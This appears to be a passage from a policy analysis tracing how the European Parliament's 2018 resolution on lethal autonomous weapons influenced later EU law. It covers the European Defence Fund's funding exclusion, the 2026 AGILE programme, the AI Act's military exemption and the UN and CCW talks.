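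EU diplomats kept working within the CCW. In August 2019 they told the expert group that technology must not outpace states' ability to uphold international law, according to the EEAS. They later argued that the CCW's credibility depended on concrete results, including progress in putting the guiding principles into practice, according to another EEAS statement.

The Council approved a joint text on the CCW before the treaty's review conference in December 2021. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Convention on certain conventional weapons* (2021) describes the text as conclusions welcoming the conference and urging more states to join the treaty. Council conclusions express a shared political line but, unlike a formal common position, do not bind governments.

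It seems unlikely that the Council has adopted a common position on autonomous weapons since May 2021. *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024), from the French research institute IRIS, notes that the EU has no formal competence in military AI and can influence it only indirectly. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, finds that the EU has a shared position on humanitarian law and on the need for meaningful human control. But it finds no unified EU approach beyond that, because defence remains largely a national matter.

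## What followed in defence funding, later votes and the treaty talks

Some of the money for European defence comes from the EU budget. Parliament legislates on that spending jointly with the Council, so it could help set binding rules for it rather than only make requests. If the 2018 resolution had any binding effect, it was most likely through EU spending law.

Timing alone is weak evidence that the resolution caused a later decision. Shared wording is better evidence, though two texts can also share wording because the same people worked on both.

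### The exclusion from the European Defence Fund

Members had tried to keep EU money out of autonomous weapons before they passed the resolution. On 13 March 2018 Parliament adopted its mandate for talks with the Council on the defence industrial programme, a forerunner of the European Defence Fund. Article 6 of the mandate covered which projects the programme could fund, and members referred back to it in September. By then the talks were over, and Sabine Lösing complained that Parliament's negotiator had ignored the majority. The resolution committed members to trying again on later programmes.

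The Commission had already proposed the next one, the European Defence Fund, in June 2018. Anna Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament, follows the clause on autonomy through the negotiations in *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a paper she wrote in a personal capacity for the campaigning organisation Article 36. The Commission had mentioned autonomy only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no obligations of its own. Under that recital, funding for weapons designed to strike "without any human control over the engagement decisions" would depend on how international law developed. International law had no specific rule on such weapons, so the recital by itself did not exclude them from funding.

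Parliament moved the subject into the binding articles with an amendment that denied funding to lethal autonomous weapons if people lacked meaningful control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". This wording almost exactly matches the resolution's definition.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the European Defence Fund on 20 February 2019. Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019) credits the group with getting the exclusion into the deal. When Parliament approved the fund that April, Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019) mentioned the exclusion alongside the vote of 12 September 2018, which it described as the group's initiative. The group had an interest in claiming credit, but its account is plausible because Reinhard Bütikofer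 was both the first signatory of the Greens' 2018 draft and the group's negotiator on the fund.

The Greens would probably have proposed the exclusion without the resolution, since Parliament had already taken a position on funding in March. The resolution may have mattered more in helping the exclusion survive the talks. The Greens lost on much else in those talks, and they complained that the fund could still pay for white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition. The exclusion of autonomous weapons survived, and it was the one on which 566 members, including the EPP, had recently taken a public position.

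### What the exclusion covers

The clause became law in April 2021 as part of Article 10(6) of the European Union's regulation on the fund, (EU) 2021/697. It bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that would carry out "strikes against humans" "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". The EU can still fund early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

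The most important change may be the words "the possibility for", which were not in the version of Parliament's amendment that Turek quotes. In 2018 Parliament had asked for control "including during deployment". Under the regulation, it seems enough that a person could exercise control. A loitering munition with a radio link and an abort button would probably qualify for funding, even if its makers expected most crews not to intervene. It was unclear whether such a munition would have met the resolution's wording.

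Turek focuses more on the exclusion's limit to strikes against humans. She connects it with weapons that use sensors to detect people, which the Red Cross and several states want to prohibit. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover a munition that targets armoured vehicles, even if nobody can recall it after launch. But armoured vehicles normally have crews, who would probably die in such an attack, and a stricter official could call that a strike against humans. The article does not settle the point, and many of the autonomous weapons that armies want are meant to attack vehicles, radars and other drones.

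The regulation's exception for countermeasures resembles the resolution's exemption for missile defences, but it is looser. It requires only a defensive purpose, which almost any army will claim for its weapons.

The fund can still support studies, design, prototypes, testing, certification and "disruptive technologies for defence" for any weapon outside the exclusion. A company could apply for money to develop software that recognises tanks, or a drone that navigates itself to a target area and waits there for an operator's approval. The exclusion probably covers research too, although it mentions only development and the regulation has separate rules for each. The ban on funding weapons that international law prohibits uses the same word, and lawmakers can hardly have meant to pay for research into those.

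The exclusion also does not restrict national spending. France or Germany could use its own money to develop a weapon that the fund may not support.

### Whether the fund enforces it

Applicants first assess their own projects. They must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, whether AI could make it indiscriminate and, where AI supports human decisions, how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of those decisions. The Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent experts, and projects that raise serious ethical issues go through a fuller assessment.

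ENAAT (2025), a network of European groups opposed to the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and says that the checks mainly rely on them. It adds that several members of Parliament and the European Ombudsman have repeatedly raised concerns about the lack of transparency. ENAAT is a committed opponent of the fund, and a check that starts with the applicant can still have value if someone competent reads the answers. But the complaint about secrecy is serious because the clause is so ambiguous that outsiders cannot say what it excludes without knowing how officials treat the vehicle-hunting munition. Even Turek, who thinks well of the clause, recommends that the fund's officials explain at international talks how they apply the test.

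Turek argues that lawmakers must have considered existing law insufficient, because the same paragraph already excludes weapons that international law prohibits, and a second rule would otherwise have been unnecessary. That doesn't quite follow, since the EU declines to pay for plenty of lawful things, and some governments may have accepted the second rule as a harmless precaution.

Her argument about the vocabulary is stronger. All 27 governments voted for a regulation that uses "meaningful human control" as a legal test, although some of them had opposed the phrase in the treaty debate. France, for example, had called "meaningful" imprecise in 2016. But the governments were voting on a whole defence fund, which ended up with €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, and few would have rejected it over one phrase. Officials reviewing grant applications can also work with a vaguer test than officers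 under fire, because they have months to decide.

### How the exclusion nearly changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), published in March, proposed a €115 million programme to give small companies quick grants for new defence technology in 2027. It excluded products that international law prohibits but did not mention autonomous weapons. Part of the money was to come from the European Defence Fund, which had an exclusion for such weapons. The omission may have been an oversight in a hurried text, but it shows that the 2021 clause was not automatically included in new defence programmes.

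The member states' negotiating mandate, set out in a Council of the European Union text dated 29 May, included an exclusion in different words. It ruled out lethal autonomous systems operating "outside a responsible chain of human command and control" and those that could not be used in compliance with the laws of war. Agence Europe's *EU member states adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament* lists the exclusion among the Council's additions.

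The Council's version was in some respects broader than the 2021 clause. It covered any action "related to" such systems, was not limited to strikes against humans, and made no exception for countermeasures. But its test was much easier to pass. A munition that chooses its own targets an hour after launch arguably still operates within a chain of command, because the officer who launched it has superiors and acts on orders. Hardly any weapon that a regular army buys would fail this test. In 2018 Parliament had focused on whether a person controls the choice of target, but the Council's wording would have required only that somebody be in charge.

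The final compromise text drops this wording and repeats the 2021 exclusion word for word. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 15 July, and the Council of the European Union sent the text to Parliament's committees on 22 July. Parliament's negotiators most likely insisted on the 2021 exclusion, since the Commission had proposed no exclusion and the Council had proposed a different one. It is hard to be sure, because the European Parliament's summary of its committees' amendments does not mention autonomous weapons.

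Parliament approved AGILE on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Council formally adopted it within a week, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026) reported. On the day of Parliament's vote, Greens/EFA announced that AGILE would boost EU sovereignty without funding lethal autonomous weapons. AGILE does not fund weapons that strike people with no possibility of human control, but it has the same gaps as the fund and can still fund some weapons that the 2018 resolution would have banned.

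AGILE's exclusion again mentions only development, a gap that may matter more here because the programme also supports field tests and the uptake of finished products. The Council's phrase "related to" would have covered all of these. AGILE's introductory paragraphs also single out "Unmanned Autonomous Systems" as a lesson of the war in Ukraine, so companies have good reason to apply with autonomous drones. Speed also makes checking harder, since both the Commission's proposal and the Council's mandate allowed officials to award grants based on an applicant's own declaration of eligibility and complete the full evaluation later.

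### Parliament's later votes

On 20 January 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and international law in civil and military uses. Janes, a defence news publisher, gives the vote as 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions. Members again wanted lethal autonomous weapons prohibited and held that a human must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. Turek notes that they also expressly recalled their 2018 position, which is evidence of its influence on Parliament's own later work but not on other institutions.

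About 53 per cent of those taking part supported the 2021 resolution, down from 82 per cent in 2018. The 2021 resolution also dealt with civilian AI and its use by public authorities, and members could object to any of that, so the drop does not show a collapse in support for a ban.

Its rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting it, was Gilles Lebreton of the French National Rally, a party that had voted against the 2018 resolution. A rapporteur has to write what a committee majority will accept, so the text is not a reliable guide to Lebreton's own views. It does suggest that the party's 2018 vote was not an endorsement of lethal autonomous weapons, and that its dislike of a common EU foreign policy may have mattered more.

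Parliament repeated its call for a treaty on 17 February 2022, in its annual resolution on security and defence policy. Members insisted on negotiations for a binding instrument that "would prohibit fully autonomous weapons". On its face, this phrase is narrower than the 2018 definition. A munition that an operator can call off by radio may not be fully autonomous, but it can still lack meaningful human control if the operator has two seconds to decide. Members may have been using shorthand in a long resolution about other things.

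Russia invaded Ukraine a week later. Both armies came to depend on drones and tried to jam each other's radio links, which strengthened the argument about losing a technological edge. A drone that can finish its attack without a link is valuable in such a war, but it is also the kind of weapon most likely to escape human control. Parliament still kept its funding exclusion when it passed AGILE, a programme whose stated purpose is to respond to the challenges of that war. The exclusion followed the narrower form of 2021 rather than the wider definition of 2018.

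The AGILE vote is much weaker evidence of members' views on the treaty, because a member can refuse to spend EU money on a weapon and still think a ban would be unwise while Russia is fighting in Europe.

### The AI Act's military exemption

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, does not regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes, as Finabel (2026), a Brussels-based organisation that works on cooperation between European armies, explains. The exemption exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and partly because lawmakers considered public international law the better framework for military AI and the use of lethal force.

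The Act still covers dual-use AI. It would therefore apply to software that recognises vehicles in camera images when sold for traffic management, but not to a version made only for a munition.

Parliament helped to write the Act and accepted the exemption. This was consistent with the 2018 resolution, which had asked for an international treaty, not an EU law on weapons. But the strength of the second reason for the exemption depends on the international law it refers to, which in 2024 still had no specific rule on autonomous weapons.

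### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took up autonomous weapons in July 2019, less than a year after the resolution. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, Gouttefarde, Bardell and colleagues (2019) asked the assembly to examine the weapons under European human rights law. The 26 signatories came from several political groups and, like members of the European Parliament, worried about an arms race.

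Gouttefarde and colleagues did not mention the 2018 resolution. They cited the 2017 open letter from AI experts, which Parliament had also cited, and the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, whose definition of the weapons they found ambiguous. The two assemblies probably sounded alike because they had read the same letter. Gouttefarde and colleagues also wrote that a majority of UN member states had established a ban in principle in 2018. That overstates what happened in Geneva, where most states agreed to keep some form of human control but did not agree on a ban.

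The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second followed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York the next year. The General Assembly votes by majority, so Russia could oppose these resolutions but not block them. Austria led the effort. It had supported a ban before the European Parliament's 2018 vote and had preferred to work outside a common EU position, so it is difficult to credit Parliament with Austria's initiative.

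In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to move from discussing international rules on autonomous weapons to drafting them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the parties did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

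Parliament had asked for negotiations on a binding prohibition, so eight years later it has part of what it wanted. The timing is little evidence that its resolution helped bring this about. The agreement needed the consent of the United States and Russia, neither of which had any reason to follow a European resolution, and Badell and Schmitt had already found that the resolution did not shape the work of European diplomats in Geneva. The war in Ukraine, the General Assembly's votes and 13 years of talks are all more likely influences.

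The funding exclusion is a more plausible route for the 2018 wording into the new talks. Every EU government has voted for a law that makes meaningful human control a condition for funding, and Commission officials have had to apply that condition to real projects since 2021. Turek hoped that negotiators would use this experience as a reference point for a treaty. If they do, they will be working from the version the Council agreed to, which refers to the "possibility" of control and covers only strikes against humans.
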